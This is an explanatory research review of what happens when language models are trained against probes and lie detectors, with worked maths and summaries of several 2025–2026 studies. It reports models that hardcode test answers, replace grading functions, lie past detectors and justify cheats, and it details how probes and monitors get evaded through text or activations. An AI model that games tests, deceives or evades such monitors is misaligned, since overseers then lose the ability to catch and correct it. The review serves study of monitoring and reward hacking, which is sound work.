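An invented model with only two adjustable numbers shows how much the missing term can matter. One number, $a$, sets the probability of cheating, $p = \sigma(a)$, and the other, $c$, sets the probe's score on a cheat, $s = \sigma(c)$. A cheat always passes the checker and earns 1. An honest attempt passes half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average, and the probe gives it a score of 0. With $\lambda = 1$,

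$$J = 0.5(1-p) + p(1-s)$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a} = p(1-p)(0.5 - s), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial c} = -p\,s(1-s)$$

Suppose the model initially cheats in 50% of responses and each cheat gets a probe score of 0.9. A policy-gradient method changes only $a$, because $c$ has no effect on the probability of any response. Cheating declines towards zero, and any remaining cheat would still get a score of 0.9.

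The full gradient also lowers $c$, the score on a cheat. If training takes small steps of the same size in both numbers, cheating falls to about 7% by the time $c$ has dropped to 0.5. After that, cheating brings more reward than honesty, so it becomes more frequent again, returning to 50% when $c$ reaches 0.1 and then rising further. By the time cheating is back at 50%, the average probe score has fallen from 0.45 to 0.05, so the developers would see a large improvement even though the model cheats as often as it did at the start.

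### What happens when the loss includes the probe

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used a loss of this kind to make language models less willing to answer harmful requests. For each token of a sampled response, the loss was

$$\max(0,\, 1 + z)$$

where $z$ is the probe's output before any squashing, positive for harmful content. The loss reaches zero once every activation lies on the harmless side of the probe's boundary by a margin of 1. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the loss did fall to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations had crossed the boundary while the models went on complying. A KL term kept the models close to their starting versions on ordinary requests and did not prevent this. Refitting the probe throughout training did reduce harmful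 compliance, though many of the resulting answers were disrupted text rather than refusals.

As written, the loss has no text term, so any change in behaviour had to come through the activations. This was possible because a model computes its next token from its activations. Training on text can also change the activations, because the same weights produce both.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two terms and then compares training with and without the activation term. The researchers work at Goodfire, which develops this kind of training. In one task, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the prompt forbade it to open a file that contained the target. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting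 a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated this cheating, whether or not the algorithm differentiated through the probe.

The original probe lost much more accuracy when training differentiated through it than when training did not. Fel and colleagues ran the trained models on the same set of texts, written by the starting model, so any change in the probe's accuracy had to come from the activations. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, so that guessing scores 0.5. Before training it was 0.98. After 150 updates it had fallen to 0.57 in the models whose training differentiated through the probe, and to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the others. A new probe fitted to the trained models reached 0.97 or 0.98 in every case, so differentiating through the original probe had moved the information without removing it.

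They found the same pattern with harmful answers, though with only one training run for each setting. They measured the probe by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the probe ranks every pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Differentiating through the probe reduced its AUC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86.

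These versions of training also differ in how quickly they change behaviour, which might account for some of the gap. A comparison by Fel and colleagues is therefore more informative. They took a training method that acted on the model only through its token probabilities and added a loss differentiated through the original probe. Adding this loss lowered that probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in one model and from 0.84 to 0.74 in another.

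Their mathematical analysis helps to explain why the information tends to move rather than disappear. They consider a two-layer linear network that has learned to use an unwanted feature of its input. A fixed filter then removes the direction that encodes the feature, which corresponds to the limit of a very strong penalty. The feature still helps with the task, so the task loss immediately begins to rebuild it in whatever space the filter leaves open. The rebuilding starts at a rate of about

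$$\lVert P w_{\text{out}} \rVert \, \beta$$

where $\beta$ measures how useful the feature is for the task and $Pw_{\text{out}}$ is the part of the output layer's weights that the filter leaves intact. The more the task rewards the feature, the faster it returns. It comes back along a direction that the output layer already reads, and a new linear probe can find it there. This happens without any search for a hiding place, and for that reason Fel and colleagues prefer the word "circumvention" to "obfuscation", which suggests an intention.

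### What the proof leaves open

Even without the activation term, a model can learn which texts produce low scores, and OpenAI's experiment with written reasoning showed that this alone can lead to concealment.

The proof also doesn't imply that activations on a given text stay the same. The invented model had one number for its text and another for its activations, but in a real network the same weights affect both. Suppose a policy-gradient update with step size $\eta$ changes the weights. To a first approximation, the probe's score on some fixed text $y'$ changes by

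$$\Delta s(y') \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_y\big[A(y)\; \nabla s(h_\theta(y')) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is zero if the changes that make response $y$ more likely are unrelated to the changes that affect the score on $y'$. There is no reason to expect that in a network that uses the same layers for both. The score on $y'$ may go up or down, and the penalty can influence the direction because it is part of $A(y)$. The proof rules out a term that steers each update towards a lower score on the same text, but not a lower score as a side effect.

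Such a side effect can then feed back into the reward. If the score on a certain kind of cheat drifts down, the penalty on that cheat shrinks in the next batch. The task reward may then be enough to make the cheat spread, even though its disguise was only a side effect of training. Scoring the responses with a frozen copy of the model would prevent this, because changes to the trained model's activations could not alter the copy's score for a given response.

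The proof may not cover other training algorithms, even if they receive only a number. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the weights towards the copies with the highest reward. If it scores each copy by that copy's own activations, it compares different encodings as well as different texts, so it puts pressure on the encoding. Choosing between saved checkpoints involves a similar comparison, on a much smaller scale.

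### How far activations drift in ordinary training

If activations change as a side effect, they should also change when there is no penalty on them. *The Obfuscation Atlas* measured this in a task where a model had to write a Python function and could see the test case that would decide its score. The model could solve the problem or hardcode the answer by writing a function that just returns the expected output. The reward also penalized length, so hardcoding gave the highest reward.

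The researchers trained models on this task without a probe penalty, and the models learned to hardcode answers. Before training, general deception probes fitted to examples from outside the programming task detected hardcoded answers with an AUC of about 0.99. After training, their AUC was between 0.38 and 0.66. At 0.38, the probe gave the honest program a higher deception score than the hardcoded one in 62% of pairs. A new probe fitted to examples from the task itself still reached an AUC of 1.00.

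So the activations still distinguished hardcoded programs from genuine ones, but no longer in the way they distinguished lies from honest statements. General probes fitted after training also did badly. They should have worked if the whole concept of deception had only moved to a new direction. It seems instead that the models stopped representing hardcoding in the same way as other kinds of deception. Their text supports this, as the share of responses that endorsed hardcoding as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% after it. A low score on a deception probe may then be accurate, because the model no longer represents hardcoding as deceptive, and still be useless to a developer who wants to catch hardcoding.

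The fresh probe's perfect score is less reassuring than it looks. Code that returns a fixed answer looks different from code that computes it, and the probe may be detecting that difference rather than anything like an awareness of cheating. Fitting the probe also requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour. Developers don't have these for unspoken motives, which are where they most need a general probe.

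*The Obfuscation Atlas* also compared this training with runs that included a probe penalty. The penalty did not increase the drift, which agrees with the proof. But the models could reach honest solutions on the task tested, and the penalty might have a larger effect on tasks where they can't.

Some drift is easier to repair. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to nearly chance level within 1,500 further steps. An affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the new activations to line them up with the old ones, restored the probes in all nine cases. Researchers can fit the map by running both versions of the model on the same unlabelled texts. A developer could therefore recalibrate a probe this way at regular intervals during training.

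Some reinforcement learning barely moves the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary comparison between base models and the same models after reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the two sets of activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The researchers left the reinforcement-learned models out of their main study because these had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after training changes a model. The amount of drift evidently depends on the training run, and perhaps on whether the run teaches the model to do something it previously represented as wrong.

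How far a concept moves is also a poor guide to whether an old probe still works. In one of Fel and colleagues' models, trained without any gradient through the reader, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless answers rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. A probe can separate the two groups without pointing along the average difference, so developers have to test the probe on labelled examples from the trained model.

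### When no honest response earns a good reward

Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that models rewarded for evading a monitor did so partly through their activations, although some probe designs remained effective. In an ordinary task, by contrast, a model can usually satisfy both the checker and the probe by behaving well. If the reward depends on the bad behaviour itself, the model can improve only by evading the monitor.

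Suppose four attempts at the macro task all cheat and pass the checker, with probe scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. Each earns the same task reward, minus its probe score. When the algorithm subtracts the group's average, the task reward cancels, leaving −0.25, −0.15, −0.05 and +0.45. The whole update therefore favors the least detectable cheat over the other three.

If we replace the most conspicuous cheat with an honest solution that passes the checker and has a probe score of 0.1, the honest solution's relative reward is +0.35, compared with +0.25 for the least detectable cheat. Training still reinforces some evasion, but less than it reinforces the honest solution. If the honest attempt fails the checker instead, its relative reward is −0.40, the lowest in the group, so training discourages it more than any of the cheats.

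This may also help explain why activations change more in a setting without a good honest option. In such a setting, the relative rewards $A(y)$ in the formula for $\Delta s(y')$ reflect little besides the probe's score at every update. If learning to write low-scoring text also tends to lower the score on other text, these side effects add up instead of cancelling.

GRPO can strengthen this pressure because it usually divides the relative rewards by their spread within the group. When every response earns the same task reward, even tiny differences in probe score then affect training as much as large ones would. Fel and colleagues avoided this in their number task by scaling the penalty with the spread of the task rewards, so the penalty was zero in any group where those rewards were equal. This removes the incentive to evade the probe when all the attempts cheat equally well, but it also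 leaves the cheating in those groups unpenalized. Their probes may have kept working partly because of this choice, so a plain penalty might not give the same result.

An ordinary task can become this kind of setting if it is too hard for the model to solve honestly, because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. Before adding a probe penalty, developers could check by hand how many groups of sampled responses contain at least one honest solution that passes. If few do, the penalty will mostly favor cheating responses that the probe is less likely to detect over other cheating responses.

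## What happened when models were trained against lie and cheating detectors?

Researchers have trained models against lie and cheating detectors on several tasks where the models could have responded honestly. Some models stopped cheating entirely, while others ended up lying in more than 90% of their responses, mostly in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended largely on which lies the detector missed at the start and how strongly training pushed the model towards them.

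### The tasks and the detectors

*The Obfuscation Atlas* also tested probe penalties on its coding task, in which hardcoding the expected output gets the highest reward. The researchers trained four language models, subtracting a deception probe's score from the reward and varying the weights of this penalty and the KL penalty. A trained model could end up honest, keep hardcoding and be detected by the probe, or hardcode without triggering the probe, through either an obfuscated policy or obfuscated activations.

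Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector at an earlier stage, when labellers decide which of two responses is better. They imagined a developer with cheap labellers, who prefer a pleasing lie when they don't notice that it's a lie, and expensive ones, who prefer the truth. The detector reads the model's activations on each response and sends suspected lies to an expensive labeller. Cundy and Gleave point out that simply giving labellers a "deception alarm" creates the same arrangement.

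Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. In one, an assistant inside a phone app has access to a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and in the deceptive reply the assistant denies it. The detector was a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted to 5% of the data.

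Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed values: 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for a truthful reply and −1 for a lie that it catches. The model's best strategy is therefore to lie when the detector will miss it. They trained models on the resulting labels in two ways. With GRPO, a reward model learns to predict the labellers' preferences and then scores the target model's own responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the target model on the dataset's fixed pairs, making the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a reward model or new responses.

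A third detector was built to catch one specific cheat. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) gave programming exercises to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A flaw in the grading let the model replace the function that tested its code with one it wrote itself. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the flaw. Before training, the model exploited the flaw, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 updates without any protection, it cheated in 79% of its responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

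The researchers fitted a probe to examples of this cheating. Whenever it flagged a response, they subtracted 3 points, the full reward for a correct solution. Code that compiled earned another half point. For comparison, they replaced the probe with a language model judge, with the true labels, and with a version of those labels that had errors added at random. They also tried screening, which leaves flagged responses out of the update instead of penalising them. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

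### How large the penalties have to be

Raising either the probe penalty or the KL penalty made an honest outcome much more likely in all four models in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. When both penalties were high enough, the honest models passed all the tests as often as models that had no incentive to hardcode, so avoiding the cheat did not measurably reduce their ability.

With weaker penalties, the models could learn obfuscated policies. Some responses presented hardcoding as a sensible engineering decision, and others surrounded it with irrelevant text. Still others hardcoded the answer in the part that the grader ran, then admitted it in the part that the grader ignored. Such a response may deserve a low deception score, but it still isn't working code. Refitting the probe during training had little effect on how often models ended up honest, as one would expect if the evasion was in the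 text.

The formula for the best policy, which an earlier section used without deriving it, helps to explain why both penalties matter. Let $r(y)$ be the total reward, including the probe penalty, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$. If we put this into the quantity that training maximises, it becomes

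$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

In an invented example, a model can answer a coding problem in three ways. A justified cheat comes with an argument for why it is acceptable.

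| | Starting share | Task reward | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Plain cheat | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Justified cheat | 0.01 | 1 | 0.3 |

The reward is the task reward minus $\lambda$ times the probe score. The formula then gives these shares at the end of training:

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Honest | Plain cheat | Justified cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 6% | 85% | 9% |
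| 1 | 0.1 | 81% | under 1% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 18% | under 1% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.1 | over 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

A penalty of $\lambda = 1$ is enough to remove the incentive for the plain cheat, but the justified cheat still earns a reward of 0.7, against 0.4 for honesty. The model stays mostly honest at $\beta = 0.1$ only because it started out giving honest answers 90 times as often as justified cheats. The difference in reward multiplies the odds of a justified cheat by $e^{0.3/0.1}$, or about 20, so honest answers remain more common. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 squares that factor to about 400, which makes justified cheats more common than honest answers.

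With $\lambda = 3$, honesty earns 0.2 and the justified cheat earns 0.1. The reward alone now favours honesty, so the developers no longer depend on the KL penalty. The two rewards are equal at $\lambda = 2.5$, where the penalty for the cheat's extra 0.2 in probe score cancels the 0.5 it gains on the task.

Now suppose the model finds a better justification, with a probe score of 0.05 instead of 0.3. This is lower than the score for honesty, so every increase in $\lambda$ favours the justified cheat over the honest answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the honest share is 27% with $\lambda = 1$, 12% with $\lambda = 3$ and under 1% with $\lambda = 10$. A stronger KL penalty can still help. With $\lambda = 3$, raising $\beta$ to 0.5 increases the honest share from 12% to 96%. But the penalty works by keeping the model close to where it started, which also limits what the model can learn about the task.

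A larger penalty therefore works only while the probe gives honest responses the lowest score. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, however, obfuscated policies often had lower probe scores than honest ones by the end of training. Large penalties may have worked there anyway because the formula describes where training ends up if it tries every response often enough, and a real run may never get there. If a heavy penalty removes hardcoding early, the model may never try combining it with a convincing justification.

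The KL weight, $\beta$, had a similar effect in the experiment with labellers. Cundy and Gleave found that with a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO led to undetected lies in about 90% of responses when $\beta$ was below 0.05. Deception fell towards zero as $\beta$ rose. With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, the KL weight mattered much less. At a weight of 0.001, the replies also degenerated into a single template. At higher weights, the KL penalty was part of the reason the model stayed honest.

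This protection depends on starting with a mostly honest model, and Llama's developers had already trained it to be honest. It also depends on developers being willing to use a strong KL penalty, and Cundy and Gleave note that KL penalties are getting weaker in the training of reasoning models.

### The lies that a detector misses

Cundy and Gleave could choose what share of lies the detector caught by moving its threshold, though catching more lies also meant more false alarms. In models trained with GRPO, lying dropped abruptly once the detector caught around 70 to 75% of lies. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its responses, while another trained with a detector that caught 95% lied in 8%.

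This is much higher than it would be if the detector missed lies at random. Suppose it caught a random share $t$ of them. The average value of a lie would then be

$$-1 \cdot t + 2(1-t) = 2 - 3t$$

which is less than the value of the truth, 1, whenever $t$ is above one third. At a detection rate of 60%, a random lie would be worth just 0.2. Lying still paid for the GRPO models because the misses weren't random. The detector's score depended partly on how a reply was worded, so the models could learn to produce the lies it missed.

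Most of the deceptive model's responses scored just below the threshold that Cundy and Gleave used in training, but many scored well above truthful replies. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, though with more false alarms. The model had learned to get past one particular threshold, but the detector's scores still contained some information about which responses were lies.

In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, a probe prevented cheating better than its accuracy would suggest. It classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training, but all three models trained with its penalty had a cheating rate of 0% afterwards. With labels that were right 90% of the time, one run in three learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of cheating.

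The difference might also come from the kind of mistakes involved. No run with the probe penalty contained more than three cheating responses out of about 50,000, so almost all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms, which can slow down learning but don't reward cheating. The random errors in the labels, however, let a tenth of all cheats through. A cheat earned 3.5 points if it got through and 0.5 if it didn't, an average of 0.8, while an honest but wrong answer usually earned 0.5. On any problem too hard for the model, cheating therefore earned more on average. A penalty of 4 points instead of 3 would have lowered the average for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished false alarms more heavily.

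The same team later repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds and twice as many updates in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). They replaced the specialised probe with a general one fitted to examples of deception from outside programming. This time most runs with a probe penalty ended in cheating, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

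Much of this failure can be explained without the model learning to evade the probe. On a labelled set of coding responses, the general probe caught only 51% of cheats at the threshold the researchers used. At that rate, the average cheat would earn about 2 points ($0.51 \times 0.5 + 0.49 \times 3.5$), while Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25 on average with a comparable rate of false alarms. So cheating earned more reward on average from the start of training.

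But evasion did make matters worse. Labels with random errors, even those right only 70% of the time, prevented cheating at least as well as the probe or the language-model judge, because random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. So Wong and colleagues argue that a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

A specialised probe again did much better. Wong and colleagues let three runs learn to cheat, fitted a probe to the results and then repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs cheated. The probe also suppressed cheating on seven new seeds, although the activations in those runs drifted in a direction that lowered the probe's scores. But this method requires two full training runs, one to collect examples of the cheat and another to prevent it, which would be too expensive for most commercial models.

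A general probe can sometimes be enough if developers accept many false alarms. In another task, the model answered patients' questions and could earn partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient had suggested. A probe for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) made no difference at first. Wong and colleagues then lowered its threshold, which raised the share of sycophantic answers it flagged from 18% to 75%, but it also flagged 48% of the others. They also used easier questions and replaced the penalty with screening. The model's rate of agreeing with wrong diagnoses fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model with no incentive to do so.

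Similar changes achieved little on a task where the model wrote biographies and learned to pad them with invented facts. The hallucination probe had caught 68% of such biographies in the researchers' test examples, but it caught only about 30% of those the model wrote during training. Developers usually test a detector on cheats that an earlier model produced, and a new model may cheat differently.

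### How hard training searches

The training algorithm also affects whether a model learns to tell lies that a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave used the same labelled data for GRPO and DPO. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the DPO-trained model lied in 15% of its responses, and DPO kept the rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. As the detector got worse, deception under DPO increased gradually, without the jump seen with GRPO.

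Their explanation is that by comparing several of the model's own replies, GRPO can find wording that gets a lie past the detector. DPO uses only one pair of replies for each question. It can learn that labellers prefer lies more often when the detector is weak, but it has trouble learning what distinguishes an undetected lie from a detected one.

The honest GRPO results also depended partly on an imperfect reward model. When the detector caught 90% of lies, the labels contained few successful ones, and the reward model didn't learn to recognise them. Cundy and Gleave also tried a reward model trained on the true values instead of the labellers' choices, which generally led to more deception at the same detection rate. It is hard to say how the method would work with more capable models, because they expect larger models to yield better lie detectors but also better reward models, which need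 fewer examples to learn which lies are rewarded.

Algorithms that learn from the model's own responses generally produce more capable models than DPO does. Choosing DPO is therefore similar to raising the KL weight, because both reduce the model's search for ways to evade the detector by limiting how much it can learn.

In *Steering RL Training*, screening out flagged responses so that they had no effect on the update was less reliable than penalizing them. One of the three runs with probe screening ended in cheating, and the signs that a model was evading the probe came from that run, not from the penalty runs. As that run went on, the probe became less accurate, and the model's code contained more comments, including some that misdescribed what the code did. By then the probe was also flagging more than half of all responses, which left so few in each update that a handful of missed cheats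 had a large effect.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every successful cheat from the training data, the model still learned to cheat in four of ten runs. They did not count responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem as cheating, so these stayed in the data and taught the model to replace the tests. Screening withholds the reward for cheating but, unlike a penalty, does not discourage it, so the model can still learn to cheat from similar responses that remain.

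In Wong and colleagues' study, models cheated less often in runs where the penalty made up a larger part of the reward. But the strongest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the weight of a correct solution, led to a new failure. In 40% of these runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote trivial code that the probe did not flag. When most responses are penalized, a useless response that avoids the penalty can earn the highest reward in its group.

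Wong and colleagues trained models against a language-model judge, which reads the text and not the activations. Among responses that cheated, the share with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without a judge to 29% with one. On three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same responses. Keeping one of them as a held-out monitor would have given a developer little protection, because all of the judges had similar weaknesses.

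Models were less likely to learn to cheat when the starting model could solve more of the problems honestly, with or without a detector. Wong and colleagues trained models on a hard set of problems, where the starting model solved 20%, and an easy set, where it solved 49%. Without monitoring, models learned to cheat in all ten runs on the hard set and in six of ten on the easy set. This fits the formula, in which a higher starting share of honest answers and a higher average reward for them both favour honesty.

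### A disagreement about the activations

Wong and colleagues also disagree with *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which found that a probe penalty encourages obfuscated policies but doesn't add to the drift in a model's activations. They gave the same text to the trained model and its starting version and compared the probe's scores. In runs with a penalty from the general probe, the trained model's scores averaged 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The models first learned to cheat with text that the probe already missed, and their activations changed only once cheating had become common. Wong and colleagues conclude that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to teach a model to evade a probe by changing its activations.

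The researchers found the largest fall at the layer the probe was reading and at a nearby earlier layer. Probes at later layers, which they had fitted to the same examples but not used in training, showed no fall like this. If training had simply changed whether the model represents cheating as deceptive, one might expect a fall at more layers.

A researcher from the team behind the Atlas has replied that training on examples of cheating can by itself explain most of the change. In a model trained without any probe penalty, scores on fixed examples of cheating also fell, by 0.17. He then trained the starting model, without a probe, to imitate text from the models that had evaded the probe. Its scores fell by 0.27, about as much as in the models that had produced the text. In a short quiz, the imitating model also gave more answers that endorsed replacing the tests. He argues that the monitored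 layer changes most because it already carried the clearest signal of deception.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because the imitation experiment suggests that a penalty can change activations without acting on them directly. The penalty can favour cheats that look more innocent, and learning to write those can change how the model represents cheating. This is consistent with both the proof that policy-gradient methods have no term pushing activations away from the probe and Wong and colleagues' finding that activations can move further with a penalty. For a developer who relies on the probe, the practical result is the same whether the penalty changes activations directly or indirectly.

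Wong and colleagues found no drift when they used the probe for screening, even in runs where the model learned to cheat. They take this as a reason to use probes for screening rather than for penalties. However, cheats that pass the screening already have low scores, so those scores may have had little room to fall.

### How far the results go

The experiments differ in ways that explain some of the disagreement between them.

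| | Models | How the detector entered training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Obfuscation Atlas* | Four language models | Penalty in the reward | Honest if the probe and KL penalties were high enough |
| Cundy and Gleave | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Labels for preference training | 8% to 93% lies with GRPO, depending on the detector |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | Penalty or screening, specialised probe | No cheating in three penalty runs, one cheating run in three with screening |
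| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Penalty or screening, general and specialised probes | Most runs with the general probe penalty cheated |

Cundy and Gleave's detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so all of the evasion they found was in the text. Wong and colleagues read the trained model's activations, which takes less compute in practice but lets the model evade the detector by changing either its text or its activations. They also used a KL weight of only 0.001, so their models could move much further from the starting version. Their results therefore don't contradict those from *The Obfuscation Atlas* with a strong KL penalty.

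Most runs in *Steering RL Training* ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal of it. If a penalty failed in 30% of runs, it would still succeed in three out of three runs about a third of the time ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). The three clean runs with the specialised probe are therefore encouraging, but too few to establish that it is reliable.

All the models with sizes listed in the table are small by current standards, and Qwen3-4B worked without a chain of thought. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to infer much about frontier models. A more capable model might find honest solutions more often, or it might be better at finding what a detector misses.

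The tasks were also short, and each had a loophole that the researchers had planted or already understood, so they could count the cheats without relying on the detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on the relevant data. Without labelled lies, a developer can't measure that rate or tell whether it is high enough to stay above the threshold at which their GRPO models switched from honesty to lying.

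## Can an internal signal serve as a reward and still work as a monitor?

Hallucination is a convenient test of whether a reader can supply a reward and stay accurate, because factual claims are easier to check than motives. A web search can often settle whether a claim is true. In the *Features as Rewards* pipeline, introduced earlier, Prasad and colleagues ask the model to repair a claim that a probe flags as possibly false, rather than penalising the model for it. Other probes then score the repair.

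### From a flagged claim to a reward

The target model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues had it write four long answers to each of about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked each one up on the web. It did this twice and kept a verdict only if both checks agreed. Of the 5 million claims, it judged 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and left the rest undecided.

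The researchers fitted four probes to Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. If that probability is at least 0.7, Gemma receives a new prompt that asks it to maintain, correct or retract the claim and to write a short continuation. A retraction withdraws the claim without having to supply the right fact. The other two probes estimate the probability that a correction or a retraction succeeded. The researchers fitted these two to Gemini's verdicts on about 630,000 repairs that Gemma wrote before training.

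During reinforcement learning, Gemma writes 32 repairs for each flagged claim, and the algorithm reinforces those with above-average rewards. Only the repair earns a reward, so the model gains nothing by making the original false claim harder to detect. Slightly simplified, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -0.2 & \text{if the repair is illegible or badly formatted} \\ 0 & \text{if it is vague or mentions the grading} \\ \mathrm{clip}(p_c) & \text{for any other correction} \\ 0.65 \cdot \mathrm{clip}(p_r - \lambda) & \text{for any other retraction} \end{cases}$$

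where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two probes' estimates and "clip" keeps a value between 0.1 and 0.95.

The researchers include $\lambda$ because retractions are easier to learn than corrections. After each round, they add $0.2(\hat{r} - 0.4)$ to it, where $\hat{r}$ is the share of retractions among the repairs. If that share stays at 90%, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 per round. After five rounds, a retraction with a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.26 instead of 0.585, which is less than a correction with a score of 0.3 earns.

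At first, the model mostly took the easier option of retracting false claims instead of fixing them. After 60 updates, it correctly retracted 50% of the false claims the probes had caught and fixed fewer than 3%, down from 4% before training. By the end of training, after 360 updates, it correctly retracted 36% and fixed 16%.

### What training contributed to the 58%

Prasad and colleagues report a 58% reduction in hallucination on 999 new questions for a system that keeps the probes running while the model is in use. Their averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from.

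| | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 |
| Trained model, with repairs inserted as it writes | 9.6 |
| The same, after crediting successful repairs and subtracting damage to true claims | 7.4 |

Training reduced false claims in what the model writes on its own by 10%. Inserting repairs into the answer accounts for another 35 percentage points, because the text after a repair contains fewer false claims. The repairs themselves account for a further 13 points.

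Inserted repairs also help the untrained model. With the same probes, it achieved a reduction of about 31%, mostly from the effect on later text. The trained model achieved about 57% under the same conditions, and choosing the best of 32 repairs each time raised this to about 58%. Training therefore contributed roughly 26 of the 58 points, and most of that benefit disappears if a developer switches the probes off.

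Two cheaper forms of training did worse. When the researchers trained Gemma to imitate the graded repairs, the full system reached 39%, and the model's own writing did not improve. In an earlier version of the project, they rewarded Gemma according to its own written ratings of its repairs, and it hallucinated more. Gemma's activations contain information that its ratings lack. When the researchers chose among 256 repairs by the untrained model, the probes' choice succeeded in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for the choice based on Gemma's ratings. The researchers estimated that 300 updates would have cost at least $344,000 with Gemini and web search as the reward, compared with about $3,800 with the probes.

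The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. Its scores on standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on a test of general knowledge.

However, the trained model almost never defended a true claim that the probes had wrongly flagged, whereas the untrained model did so in 29% to 43% of cases, depending on the run. The published reward rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, and the probes that score repairs were trained only on repairs of false claims, so withdrawing a true claim could earn a high reward. In one answer about a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected an error and later said it had never heard of the case. It then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it. About 3% of answers had this kind of problem.

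### What each safeguard prevents

The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the trained model's text. The probe's score on a repair $y$ is $s(h_{\theta_0}(y))$, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. This score does not depend on $\theta$, the weights in training, so the trained model cannot raise its reward by encoding a falsehood differently, and representation drift cannot alter the reward by accident. Developers must run a second copy of the model during training to use this method.

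In their summary for general readers, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment does not support this comparison, because using the frozen copy removed any reward for changing representations. The model could still evade the probes by writing text that misleads the frozen copy too, which freezing does not prevent. The lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiments also read the original model, and some of their models still lied in more than 90% of responses.

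A probe on a frozen copy of the model is in effect an ordinary reward model, because it is a fixed function from text to a number. It can therefore be over-optimised in the way Gao and colleagues measured, with the true score rising to a peak and then falling as optimisation continues.

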